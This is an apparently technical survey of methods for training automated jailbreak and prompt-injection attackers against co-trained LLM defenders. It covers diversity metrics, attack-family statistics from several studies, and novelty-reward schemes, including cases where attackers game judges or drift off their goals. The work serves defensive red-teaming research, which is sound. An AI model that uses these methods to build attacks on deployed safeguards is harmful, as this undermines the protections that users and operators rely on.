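Contamination can inflate scores. The detector in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) caught 99.6% of attacks in a contaminated family. Excluding that family lowered the share of attacks it caught across the whole test from 80.6% to 78.4%, although the family may simply have been easy. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that another detector scored perfectly on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and zero on an unseen set. The two sets may differ in other ways, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

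Narendra used two checks for overlap. The first is the share of held-out prompts that have 13 consecutive words in common with any training prompt. The second is the share of held-out prompts whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 with that of any training prompt. Narendra accepted a source only if both shares were at most 5%.

These checks find copies and close paraphrases, but a reserved strategy can also appear in entirely new words. To catch that, the trainer has to label the strategy of each attack during co-training and discard attacks from reserved families before either model learns from them. The labels will contain mistakes, so someone should also read a sample of the attacks that passed the filter. The automatic labeller that Iyer and colleagues used was right on 92% of the 200 cases people checked.

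### How many test attacks are enough

Suppose 20 of 200 reserved attacks succeed, an ASR of 10% of attempts. The usual formula for the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for yes-or-no scores, gives

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.021

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4 points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If a second defender scored 5% on a separate set of 200 attacks, the margin on the difference would be about 5 points, and we could not be confident that the second defender was better. Using the same attacks for both defenders and comparing the results attack by attack usually narrows the margin. Halving the margin only by adding attacks takes four times as many.

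The formula breaks down when few attacks succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that it gives a margin of zero when none do, and they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small tests. With no successes in 200 attacks, the Wilson interval has an upper limit of 1.9%. If those 200 attacks cover eight families with 25 attacks each, the upper limit for each family is 13%, so blocking all 25 attacks in a family is only weak evidence that the defender resists that family.

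The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent. Suppose the 200 attacks are ten versions of each of 20 requests, and all ten versions of a request succeed or fail together. Then the test has only 20 independent observations, and the margin grows to 13 points. Real tests fall between these two extremes. Miller gives a corrected formula, which made the standard error three times larger on one reading-comprehension test. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public set of attacks that all contained the same request and differed mainly in the string added at the end. Its own test uses a replacement set built with 850 different requests.

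These margins don't account for the judge's mistakes, and they apply only to further attacks from the same families. A test with three reserved families provides only three observations of how the defender responds to an unfamiliar strategy, however many attacks each family contains.

### Measuring variety in wording and meaning

BLEU is a score for how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it to each attack, with all the other attacks as references, and takes the average:

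Self-BLEU = (1 ÷ n) × Σ BLEU(attack i, all other attacks)

A lower Self-BLEU score means more varied wording. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of attacks, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes as impractical for large collections. A more serious weakness is that an attacker can lower its score by swapping synonyms while keeping the same strategy.

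Mean pairwise embedding distance compares meanings instead. If eᵢ is the embedding of attack i, the measure is the average over all pairs of

1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The embedding-based diversity score is zero when all the embeddings point in the same direction. But embeddings capture an attack's topic as well as its strategy. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this score that compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours. A set of prompts that used a single template on many harmful topics scored 0.27, slightly higher than the 0.26 for a set that used many templates on the single topic of health. Comparing only attacks with the same goal removes much of the influence of topic.

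The mean distance between attacks also rises more slowly as strategies are added. If an attacker uses k strategies equally often, and attacks are identical within a strategy and completely dissimilar across strategies, the mean distance in a large sample is about 1 − 1/k. This is 0.5 for two strategies, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight, so going from four to eight adds only 0.125.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against using mean distance at all. They compared 21 measures on datasets in which they controlled the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, and how different the categories were. On sentences from Wikipedia, mean distance ranked the datasets much less reliably than several alternatives, and its performance also changed with the embedding model. The best single measure was graph entropy, followed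 by the Vendi score, which is described below.

Su and colleagues sorted sentences by topic, though. Attacks are often longer than a sentence, and an attack's topic is different from its strategy. Before relying on any of these measures, a trainer should test it on attacks whose strategies are already known. The score should rise when new strategies are added and stay nearly flat when only the wording changes.

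Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), which Tava introduced, compares the attacker with its own untrained version. For each goal b, let d_b be the mean embedding distance between the attacks written for that goal. After u updates,

ADR = Σ d_b(u) ÷ Σ d_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacker has kept its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter of it. Because ADR is a ratio, it does not show whether the original spread was large or small. It counts failed attacks along with successful ones. It also measures spread only within each goal, so an attacker that always used the same strategy for a given goal would have a low ADR, even if it used a different strategy for each goal.

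### Measuring variety in strategy

The most direct approach is to label the strategy of each attack and calculate the entropy of the labels:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is a family's share of the attacks. The exponential of H is the effective number of families. Four equally common families give exactly 4, while one family with a 97% share and three with 1% each give about 1.2. Liu and colleagues used a language model to assign each attack its main tactic. Their co-trained attacker had 4.6 effective tactics, compared with 1.9 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

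Entropy depends heavily on the list of families and on the labeller. An attack that combines two strategies usually gets only one label, and closely related families count as entirely different. Entropy also doesn't measure variety within a family, so a hundred copies of one story count the same as a hundred different stories.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a system for finding prompt injections, labels each successful attack by the harm it caused, the method it used, and where the attacker placed it. Separate labels make it possible to see when an attacker uses many methods but places every attack in email. *ASPIRE* reports both entropy and the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σp², which is the chance that two randomly chosen attacks have different labels.

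The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, needs no labels. It starts from a table K with the similarity of every pair of attacks, scaled so that each attack has a similarity of 1 with itself. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K ÷ n, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 for n identical attacks and n for n completely dissimilar ones. Two attacks with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38. Unlike the mean distance, the score doubles when the number of equally common, completely dissimilar strategies doubles. The score equals the effective number of families if similarity is 1 within a family and 0 between families. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises this link to other effective counts used in ecology.

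However, the score is only as good as the similarity function. With ordinary text embeddings, it mixes differences in strategy with differences in wording and topic, as the mean distance does. It also doesn't measure whether an attack works, so random text could score very well.

Coverage addresses that last problem by counting only successful attacks:

coverage = families with at least one success ÷ families on the list

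Coverage counts a family the same whether the attacker succeeds with it once or a thousand times, and it tends to rise with the number of successes. In Tava's study, the untrained attacker's 20 successes covered three of the seven families, and the 541 successes from the first three training batches covered all seven. Some of that increase probably came from the larger sample.

If the judge wrongly marks 1% of 1,536 attacks as successful, it adds about 15 false successes, enough to make a useless family look effective. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that one automatic judge may accept a reply that another rejects, and Maple and colleagues found that language-model judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. It is better to sample the same number of attacks at each check, require several successes per family, and have a person confirm the rare ones.

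### What happened to diversity in Tava's runs

Tava trained the same attacker three times, with a different random seed and 24 attacker updates each time. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of the 26 development goals. Tava scored these against the original defender so changes in the defender could not affect the result.

Faulty training can also make an attacker's attacks less diverse. To reduce this risk, Tava gave each token the same weight in long and short attacks, limited the size of each update, raised the learning rate gradually, and used clipping to discourage large changes in any token's probability.

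Tava also defined reduced diversity in advance. ADR and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75, and first-attempt success at least ten points higher than before training. Further conditions excluded attackers that produced invalid text and defenders that refused too many harmless requests. All three runs met the definition at round 12, but none had met it at round 4 or 8.

| | ADR, round 4 | ADR, round 8 | ADR, round 12 (95% interval) | First-attempt ASR, share of goals, untrained → round 12 |
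|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 4% → 85% |
| Run 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0% → 58% |
| Run 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0% → 77% |

Diversity rose early in both runs before it fell. In Run 1, ADR jumped to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Someone who checked only these early updates would have concluded that training was making the attacker more diverse.

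Part of the later decline reflects longer attacks. Even before training, long attacks on the same goal had more similar embeddings than short ones, and by the end the average attack was 1.9 times its original length in Run 1, 1.2 times in Run 2 and 2.1 times in Run 3. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, ADR at round 12 was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals were entirely below 1, so some loss of diversity remains after this correction, but they extended above 0.75, so we can't be confident that the loss was as much as a quarter. The correction is also incomplete, because the group for the longest attacks had no upper limit and by then contained nearly all the attacks in Runs 1 and 3.

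The strategies changed as well. Tava labelled each successful attack by comparing its embedding with short descriptions of seven families. The table pools all three runs:

| Family | Untrained (20 successes) | First three batches (541) | Last three batches (5,616) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical | 0.0% | 14.4% | 63.2% |
| Change of format | 65.0% | 53.2% | 15.7% |
| Invented backstory | 0.0% | 10.4% | 11.1% |
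| Overriding instructions | 30.0% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| Role play | 0.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Claims of authority | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Obfuscation | 5.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Effective number of families | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The last row gives the effective number of families, which is the exponential of the entropy H. Between the first and last batches, H falls from 1.34 to 1.11, so the effective number falls from 3.8 to 3.0. This loss of about a fifth is much smaller than the 37% to 39% loss in ADR. Measured from the untrained attacker, the effective number rises, although 20 successes are too few to support much of a conclusion.

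One reason for the difference is that the labels don't capture repetition within a family. The share of near-duplicates among attacks on the same goal rose from 0–5% before training to 13–21% at the end. Near-duplicates lower ADR but don't change the entropy if the family shares stay the same. The two measures also use different attacks. ADR is computed from attacks on the development goals, including failed ones, while the strategy shares come from successful attacks on the training goals, made while the defender was changing.

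Pooling the runs also hides a difference between Runs 1 and 3. The entropies that Tava reports for the last four updates of Run 1 correspond to only about two effective families, and fiction made up at least 79% of successes. Run 3 never dropped below about 3.5 effective families. Judging by the labels, Run 1 had largely collapsed onto one family while Run 3 still used several. Both runs finished with an ADR of 0.63, so ADR alone would not have revealed this. A trainer needs both kinds of measure, calculated separately for each run.

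Tava decided to stop after round 12 partly because of budget, and made that decision after the checks at update 22, when the ADR intervals in all three runs were already below 0.75, so the final intervals are somewhat optimistic. The study did not include an attacker trained against a frozen defender, so the results do not show whether co-training slowed the narrowing or sped it up. Tava never scored the reserved test goals, and no person checked the strategy labels, which came from the same embedding model as ADR. The study is good evidence that this attacker became less varied on these 26 goals, but it did not test whether that made the defender worse.

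### The diversity illusion

A diversity score can improve while the training data become more repetitive. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, call this the diversity illusion. They found it in self-play for mathematical reasoning, where a Challenger model writes questions and a Solver model learns to answer them.

R-Zero penalises its Challenger for writing similar questions in the same batch, using BLEU to measure similarity. A later study compared new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds and found that the share judged by a language model to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Meanwhile, the penalty fell during training, which on its own would have suggested growing variety.

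Two weaknesses in the penalty allowed this. It applied only within the current batch, so the Challenger could return to questions from earlier batches without being penalized. It also compared wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counted as different from one about cars and wheels even when both needed the same calculation.

R-Diverse, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, changes both. A code-writing model first turns each question into a short program, with names and objects replaced by generic variables, and the method compares the embeddings of these programs. It also keeps the questions from all earlier rounds and adds this penalty:

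½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

The first term discourages close copies of any one old question, and the second discourages questions that resemble the old ones in general. The Solver also retrains on some old questions so it does not forget them.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five, close to its starting score of 42.6. R-Diverse rose to 52.6 over the same five rounds. It reached 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. With these changes, the share of questions judged to be duplicates fell only from 59% to 53%.

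It is unclear how far this applies to attackers. A mathematics question has a procedure that one can write as a program, but a jailbreak has no obvious equivalent, and Li and colleagues say that their approach may not suit subjects that are hard to formalise. A trainer could have a model summarise how each attack works, leaving out the goal and the setting, and then compare the summaries, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Repeating attacks can also help in co-training, since a defender that has forgotten an old attack needs to be trained on it again.

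A trainer who measures diversity only within the current batch cannot detect an attacker that returns to old strategies. If the trainer compares only the wording of attacks, the same strategy in new words will look like a different one.

### A monitoring routine

The following schedule adapts Tava's checks and adds some for the problems above:

| When | What to log |
|---|---|
| After every attacker update | ASR per attempt and per goal, against both the original and the current defender; share of groups with a learning signal; share of invalid attacks; average length |
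| At the same time, on a fixed set of development goals | ADR with its interval, overall and for attacks of similar length; effective number of families among successes; share of the largest family; similarity to attacks from earlier rounds |
| Before every defender update | Number of attacks from reserved families that the filter removed |
| Every four rounds | Refusals of harmless requests; success of saved old attacks against the current defender; a sample of strategy labels and judge decisions, checked by a person |
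| Once, after training | Results on the reserved families |

Each development check uses 208 attacks, eight for each of 26 goals, whereas Tava's attacker generated 1,536 for a single update.

Tava set three conditions for stopping a broken run. The first was that more than 20% of attacks were invalid in three consecutive attempts at an update. The second was that the attacker succeeded on 10% or less of the goals at four consecutive checks, after earlier succeeding on at least half within eight tries. The third was that six consecutive updates were skipped for lack of a learning signal. No run met any of these conditions. They detect an attacker that has stopped working, but they would miss a collapsed attacker because it still succeeds very often, so diversity needs a separate rule.

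A cautious rule would trigger only after the whole ADR interval had been below 0.75 at three checks in a row. In Tava's runs, it would have triggered at updates 24, 24 and 22, when training was nearly or completely over. ADR itself first dropped below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. Acting on the first drop gives much earlier warning but also some false alarms, since ADR in Run 1 recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates.

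A collapse is easier to stop early than to reverse, so it makes sense to pause training on weaker evidence and then read the attacks. For example, the trainer could pause when ADR is below 0.75 at two checks in a row, or when one family accounts for more than half the successes at three in a row. These thresholds are judgement calls, and the trainer should fix them before the run starts. If reading the attacks confirms the collapse, the trainer can go back to the last checkpoint with varied attacks and change the attacker's reward or opponents.

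A run should also stop if attacks from a reserved family have reached the defender's training data. The trainer can return to a checkpoint from before the leak, or stop testing with that family and use another reserved one. Reserving at least one more family than the test needs is therefore worthwhile.

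## Rewarding a single attacker for novelty

The remedy for diversity collapse that needs the fewest resources is to keep one attacker and change its reward, so that an attack earns less if it resembles earlier ones. Researchers have tried several versions, mostly with attackers trained against a fixed target. A reward that keeps those attackers diverse may have a different effect when the defender is also learning.

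### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed a technique that rewards reinforcement-learning agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. The trainer stores every attack from the run, and each new attack x earns

reward = s − 0.001 × ln(π(x) ÷ π_ref(x)) − 0.01 × ln π(x) − overlap(x) − similarity(x)

where s is the judge's score from 0 to 1, π(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, and π_ref(x) is the reference model's probability. The second term is the KL penalty and the third is an entropy bonus. The last two terms supply the novelty reward. Overlap is the attack's Self-BLEU score against all stored attacks, and similarity is its average cosine similarity to them.

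Suppose the attacker has settled on a fictional framing that the judge scores at 0.90, and then tries a professional framing that scores 0.70. With made-up but plausible values for the other terms, the rewards are:

| Term | Repeated attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | +0.90 | +0.70 |
| KL penalty | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Entropy bonus | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| Overlap in wording | −0.95 | −0.20 |
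| Similarity in meaning | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Total | −0.63 | +0.59 |

The repeated attack would score higher if only the judge's score counted. If the attacker writes the new attack again, the stored texts already include an exact copy, so its overlap rises from 0.20 to 1 and its total drops from 0.59 to about −0.21.

The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters, and the targets were small models too. With the novelty terms, the attacker succeeded at least as often as without them, and its attacks were more varied in both wording and meaning. The reward includes both kinds of variety, so this improvement is not very surprising. It is more informative that an entropy bonus on its own, a higher sampling temperature, and a range of KL weights all failed to match it.

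Hong and colleagues also attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which has had extensive safety training, and found 196 prompts whose replies a classifier scored as toxic. But the examples in the main text are harmless questions with replies that are merely strange, such as one denying that college football is a real activity. The classifier gave these replies toxicity scores between 51% and 94%. At least some of the 196 are probably classifier errors, which the attacker found because new ways of fooling the classifier also count as novel.

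### DiveR-CT

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed two parts of this reward in *DiveR-CT*. The first was the similarity term, which they noticed stops working as the history grows. If a new attack has an average similarity of 0.20 to 10,000 stored ones, repeating it 16 times raises the average only to 0.201. The overlap term catches exact copies but not paraphrases, so the attacker can keep rewording one unusual attack. DiveR-CT instead averages over only the 16 most similar stored attacks. If that average started at 0.40, the 16 copies would raise it to 1.

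The second change concerns success. A reply that the judge scores at 0.96 isn't much more useful to a red team than one at 0.83, yet the curiosity reward always favours the higher score. DiveR-CT sets a threshold for the average score, such as 0.7, and maximises novelty as long as the attacker meets it. In simplified form:

reward = novelty + λ × (s − 0.7)

The weight λ rises while the attacker's average score is below 0.7 and falls, to zero if necessary, while the average is above 0.7. A second constraint of the same kind keeps the text from turning into gibberish.

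Zhao and colleagues tuned the methods to similar success rates to compare them fairly. Diversity in the table is a scaled Vendi score computed on embeddings of the successful attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success scored 0.010.

| ASR, share of attempts (curiosity / DiveR-CT) | Diversity, curiosity | Diversity, DiveR-CT |
|---|---|---|
| 87% / 87% | 0.076 | 0.110 |
| 69% / 69% | 0.084 | 0.123 |
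| 44% / 49% | 0.083 | 0.128 |

They then trained a GPT-2 chat model to refuse each method's attacks, using the pair with 69% ASR. On three public sets of harmful prompts, the model trained on DiveR-CT's attacks was more robust than the one trained on the curiosity attacks. This is close to the experiment missing from the AdvGRPO results, because the two attackers succeeded equally often and differed mainly in diversity. But the target stayed fixed while the attackers trained, the model was very small by current standards, and the test sets varied the harmful requests more than the strategies.

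### Varied goals first, varied styles second

Beutel and colleagues split the problem in two. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own success criterion, or extracts them from an existing collection. The attacker then receives one goal at a time, with a crude example attack. It makes several attempts in a row, five in training and ten in testing, and sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. The reward is a product:

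reward = success × similarity to the example × difference in style × length factor

The similarity factor applies only to the first attempt and the style factor only to later ones. The length factor lowers the reward for long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise look more diverse just by adding random text.

To measure style, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. From each attack's embedding, they subtract the component that lies in the span of the embeddings of all the example attacks in the batch. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates and the first represents the goal. Two attacks on the same goal in different styles might be (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44). Their cosine similarity is about 0.81, although their styles are completely different. Without the first coordinate, it is zero. The style factor is 1 minus the attack's highest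 cosine similarity to any earlier attempt in the sequence, computed after the goal component is removed.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, which stayed fixed. For jailbreaks, the results over ten attempts per goal were:

| Attacker | ASR, share of attempts | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
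| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, with style measure | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The curiosity-driven attacker was erratic, with a standard deviation of 42 points in ASR across three runs.

These success rates come from a general moderation classifier, which doesn't check whether the reply served the assigned goal. By the goals' own criteria, the attackers that made repeated attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, and the single-attempt version 15%. The attackers had largely learned to ignore the goal and draw out whatever unsafe text was easiest to get. Prompt injections did not have this problem, because the goal's criterion was the only test of success. There, the full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, with a style diversity of 0.62. The single-attempt version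 succeeded in 32%, with a style diversity of 0.56 and a wide spread between runs, so the evidence for the style reward is weaker on prompt injections.

The style factor also compares an attack only with earlier attempts at the same goal, so an attacker could use the same five styles for every goal without losing any reward.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, changes the attacker's target distribution instead of adding a bonus. The attacker learns to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward, so a slightly better strategy becomes slightly more common and doesn't take over. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, defined the reward as

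R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

where the second factor favours natural-sounding text, and β and γ set how strongly each factor counts. Return to the fictional and professional framings, treat 80% and 60% as the judge's scores, and leave out the second factor. With β = 1, the shares settle at 57% and 43%, the same as under the correction that Sinha and colleagues proposed.

Training minimises this loss:

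(ln Z + ln π(x) − ln R(x))²

Z is a learned number that should approach the sum of all rewards, which is 1.4 in the example. Suppose the attacker currently uses fiction 90% of the time. For fiction, the expression in brackets is ln(1.4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.8), or +0.45, so fiction is too common. For the professional framing, it is ln(1.4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.6), or −1.46, so that framing is much too rare. Both values reach zero when the attacker uses fiction 57% of the time and the professional framing 43% of the time.

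This method still trades diversity against success. With β = 0.1, the same two scores give fiction a 95% share, and with β = 0.01 the odds in its favor are about 3 × 10¹² to 1. The optimum has the same form as that of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if the reward is the logarithm of the judge's score. The practical advantage is that the loss works on any text, regardless of who wrote it or when. The trainer can therefore draw about half of the training attacks from a store of earlier ones, so the attacker keeps training on strategies it has almost stopped using.

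Lee and colleagues found the method very sensitive to β, especially against targets with safety training, where few attacks succeed. To fix this, they added a second stage. Starting again from the original model, they trained it to imitate all the sufficiently toxic and natural attacks from the first stage, with equal weight on each. Against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, this raised the share of successful attacks from 12% to 85%. The same attacks succeeded 23% to 77% of the time on ten models the attacker had never trained against. An attacker trained only for success reached 98% on Gemma but 0% on nine of those ten.

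In this comparison, the curiosity method found no successful attacks against Gemma and never got a reply from Llama-2-7b-chat with a toxicity score above 0.2. Llama Guard scored the replies from both models, while a different classifier scored the 196 successes, so these results add to the suspicion about those successes.

In the safety-tuning experiment, Lee and colleagues took 1,024 attacks from each of six methods and trained a separate copy of Gemma to refuse each set. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's attacks was the best at resisting attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods. None of the other copies could resist the GFlowNet's attacks. Scores on six general tasks hardly changed, but those tasks don't measure over-refusal.

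GFlowNets can still collapse. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute this to unstable training, which noisy judges make worse. They compare attacks in pairs, so Z, which is the same for both attacks, cancels out and doesn't need to be estimated. They also mask unreliable rewards and add a term that keeps the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish. They report more successful and more diverse attacks than earlier methods.

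### Active Attacks

Even a GFlowNet attacker tends to stay in a region of easy attacks while they still get high rewards. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) therefore periodically retrains the target to refuse every attack found so far, then resets the attacker to its starting weights and empties its store of attacks. This is a simple form of co-training, and the only method in this section that trains the target on the attacks during the search.

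The reset avoids the slow recovery that follows a collapse. In the two-framing example, a fresh attacker uses the professional framing in half of its attacks from the start. The trainer permanently stores successful attacks from all rounds, so the target also keeps training on the old ones.

Yun and colleagues used five rounds, after which diversity stopped rising. Retraining the target added about 6% to the training time. They then trained copies of four small models on attacks from each method and tested them on attacks from the others. The table shows the average share of attacks that the models blocked:

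| Model trained on attacks from | Curiosity attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity method | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| GFlowNet | 84% | 98% | 72% |
| Active Attacks | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Averaged over all six sources of attacks in the study, the three defenders blocked 82.86%, 91.00% and 99.71%. The table is more informative than these averages because two of the six sources were so weak that even untrained models blocked about 98% of their attacks. In the paper's headline comparison, 31.28% of the new attacks got past the GFlowNet-trained model, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet attacks got past the model trained on the new attacks. This comparison covers only one of the four targets, and the larger figure had a standard deviation of about 26 points across seeds. But the gap had the same direction for all four targets.

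The kind of diversity is less clear. Yun and colleagues noticed that GFlowNet attacks could be far apart in embedding space even when nearly all of them concerned one hazard, such as privacy. They therefore measured how often two attacks fell into different hazard categories, and found that their own attacks covered 6 of the 11 categories. But these categories don't distinguish between different ways of asking for the same thing. The published examples are mostly plain questions without any framing, so the experiment does not show that retraining the target produces new attack families.

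Some of the examples are also legitimate questions, including one about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier filed under specialised advice. A target that learns to refuse such questions will still have a high defence rate. Yun and colleagues found that general abilities held up, but they did not check whether the target refused harmless requests that resemble the attacks.

### Making the attacker choose a strategy first

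If an attacker states its strategy before writing the attack, the trainer can measure the strategy more directly. In *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the attacker plans in a reasoning section and then writes the attack. Training has three stages. The attacker first imitates 2,000 varied jailbreaks with matching plans. It then practises writing attacks that keep the original goal and differ from one another. It tries to succeed only in the last stage, first against badly weakened copies of the target and then against less weakened ones, so that it has some successes to learn from.

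In the last stage, a failed attack gets a reward of 0. A successful one gets 1 plus a bonus between 0 and 1 that depends on its diversity rank among the attacks on the same goal. If six attacks all succeed and keep the goal, their rewards are roughly 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0. Under a plain success reward, these six attacks would give GRPO no learning signal. With the bonus, the most distinctive attack gets an advantage of about +1.46 and the least distinctive about −1.46, although both succeeded. One weakness is that ranks are relative, so the most distinctive of six near-copies still gets the full bonus.

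Across eight target models, the attacker succeeded on an average of 65% of HarmBench goals, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Its diversity score averaged 0.98. A version without the initial examples scored 0.86 for diversity and succeeded on 56% of goals. Guo and colleagues report that training generally made the attacker more successful but less diverse. Much of the variety therefore seems to have come from the 2,000 initial examples, while the reward seems to have slowed its loss. The reward compares finished attacks, not plans, so it still can't distinguish a new strategy from new wording.

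*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the two completely. One model writes a general strategy, and another applies it to each harmful goal. Training updates only the strategy writer. Before querying the target, the trainer checks whether the strategy differs enough from earlier ones and whether the rewritten request still has its original goal. An attempt that fails either check ends with a penalty. Otherwise, the attacker earns a reward of 1 for defeating a weakened copy of the target and 2 for defeating the target as well.

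Liu, Zhou and colleagues also measured diversity with little reliance on embeddings. They defended the target against the first set of strategies and then attacked it again. Averaged over 16 models, Auto-RT's success rate on test goals was 38.4% before the defence and 38.2% after it. The rate for AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks from hand-written ones, fell from 55.2% to 17.9%. An attacker with many paraphrases of one strategy should do badly on this test, so it is a useful check during co-training, provided that the defence blocks strategies and not just particular texts.

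### How novelty rewards fail

The most common failure is that the attacker paraphrases an old strategy and the embedding changes enough for it to count as new. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though they had higher diversity scores. The proposed fixes all make the comparison more specific, by removing the goal from the embedding, comparing category labels, or comparing strategies before the attack is written. To distinguish attack families, the category labels would have to describe mechanisms instead of hazards. An attacker may also learn to fool the model that assigns the labels, so a person should still read samples.

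Attackers also drift away from the harmful goal, because changing the subject is an easy way to make an attack different. Jailbreak-R1 and Auto-RT both withhold the novelty reward from attacks that fail a goal check. Scoring attacks with a separate criterion for each goal serves the same purpose. But when Beutel and colleagues averaged that score with a general classifier's score for jailbreaks, the attacker could satisfy the classifier without pursuing the goal.

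A third problem is that the attacker can be rewarded for novel attacks that fail. In the worked example for the curiosity reward, the new attack would total −0.11 if it failed completely, which is still better than the −0.63 for the repeated attack that works. Multiplying the rewards prevents this because an attack with zero success then gets zero reward. Jailbreak-R1 also prevents it by rewarding novelty only after a success. DiveR-CT's constraint gives weaker protection because it applies to the average, so an attacker could meet a threshold of 0.7 by writing reliable attacks 70% of the time and novel but useless ones the rest of the time.

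Weights are hard to set because the right value depends on everything else in the reward. When Zhao and colleagues used their nearest-neighbour term in the curiosity method without changing the weight on success, ASR fell from 69% to 48%. ASR also fell sharply when the curiosity method was used with its default weights against models with stronger safety training. One option is to make the weights adjustable, as DiveR-CT does. Another is to use ranks, which always have the same scale. Hong and colleagues suggest a training method that puts the main reward first and pursues novelty only after that.

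Rewarding an attacker for novelty also encourages it to find new mistakes by the judge. DiveR-CT reduces the incentive to exploit these mistakes by not rewarding extreme scores. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier, DiveR-CT's success rate held up better than those of the other methods. But that classifier came from a project for Danish, so it is an odd choice for checking English replies.

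### Adding a novelty reward to co-training

The methods differ in how much their targets changed during the attacker's training:

| Method | Source of variety | Target during attacker training |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven | Penalty for resembling any earlier attack | Fixed |
| DiveR-CT | Penalty for resembling the nearest earlier attacks | Fixed |
| Beutel and colleagues | Varied goals; different style on each attempt | Fixed |
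| GFlowNet | Sampling in proportion to reward | Fixed |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Bonus for rank within a group | Weakened copies, prepared in advance |
| Auto-RT | Penalty for repeating a strategy | Fixed, plus a weakened copy |
| Active Attacks | GFlowNet, with resets | Retrained after each round |

In co-training, the defender gets stronger with every round, so a fixed weight on novelty tends to count for more as successes become rarer. The curiosity method had the same problem with better-defended models. It is safer to reward novelty only when an attack succeeds, and to add weakened targets if successes become too rare to learn from.

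The trainer also has to decide which past attacks to compare new ones with. A penalty based on the whole history would discourage old attacks, including those the defender has forgotten how to resist and should be trained on again. One option is to compare new attacks only with those from the last several rounds.

A novelty reward also makes leaks from reserved families more likely, because an attacker rewarded more for unfamiliar strategies will eventually try the reserved ones. Filtering out attacks from those families before the attacker's update is therefore more important than with a plain success reward.

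## Keeping an archive of distinct attacks

With a novelty reward, the trainer has to decide how much success to give up for variety. Quality-diversity search avoids that decision by comparing only attacks of the same kind. A new role-play attack has to beat the best role-play attack found so far, but it never competes with an attack written in code.

### How MAP-Elites works

The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. One of their examples is finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. The user chooses the features (here height and weight) and divides each one into ranges or categories. Every combination of these is a cell, and the grid of cells is the archive. The algorithm puts some random solutions into their cells and then repeats four steps:

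1. Pick a filled cell at random.
2. Make a changed copy, or mutation, of the solution stored there.
3. Measure the copy's features, which determine its cell, and its performance.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

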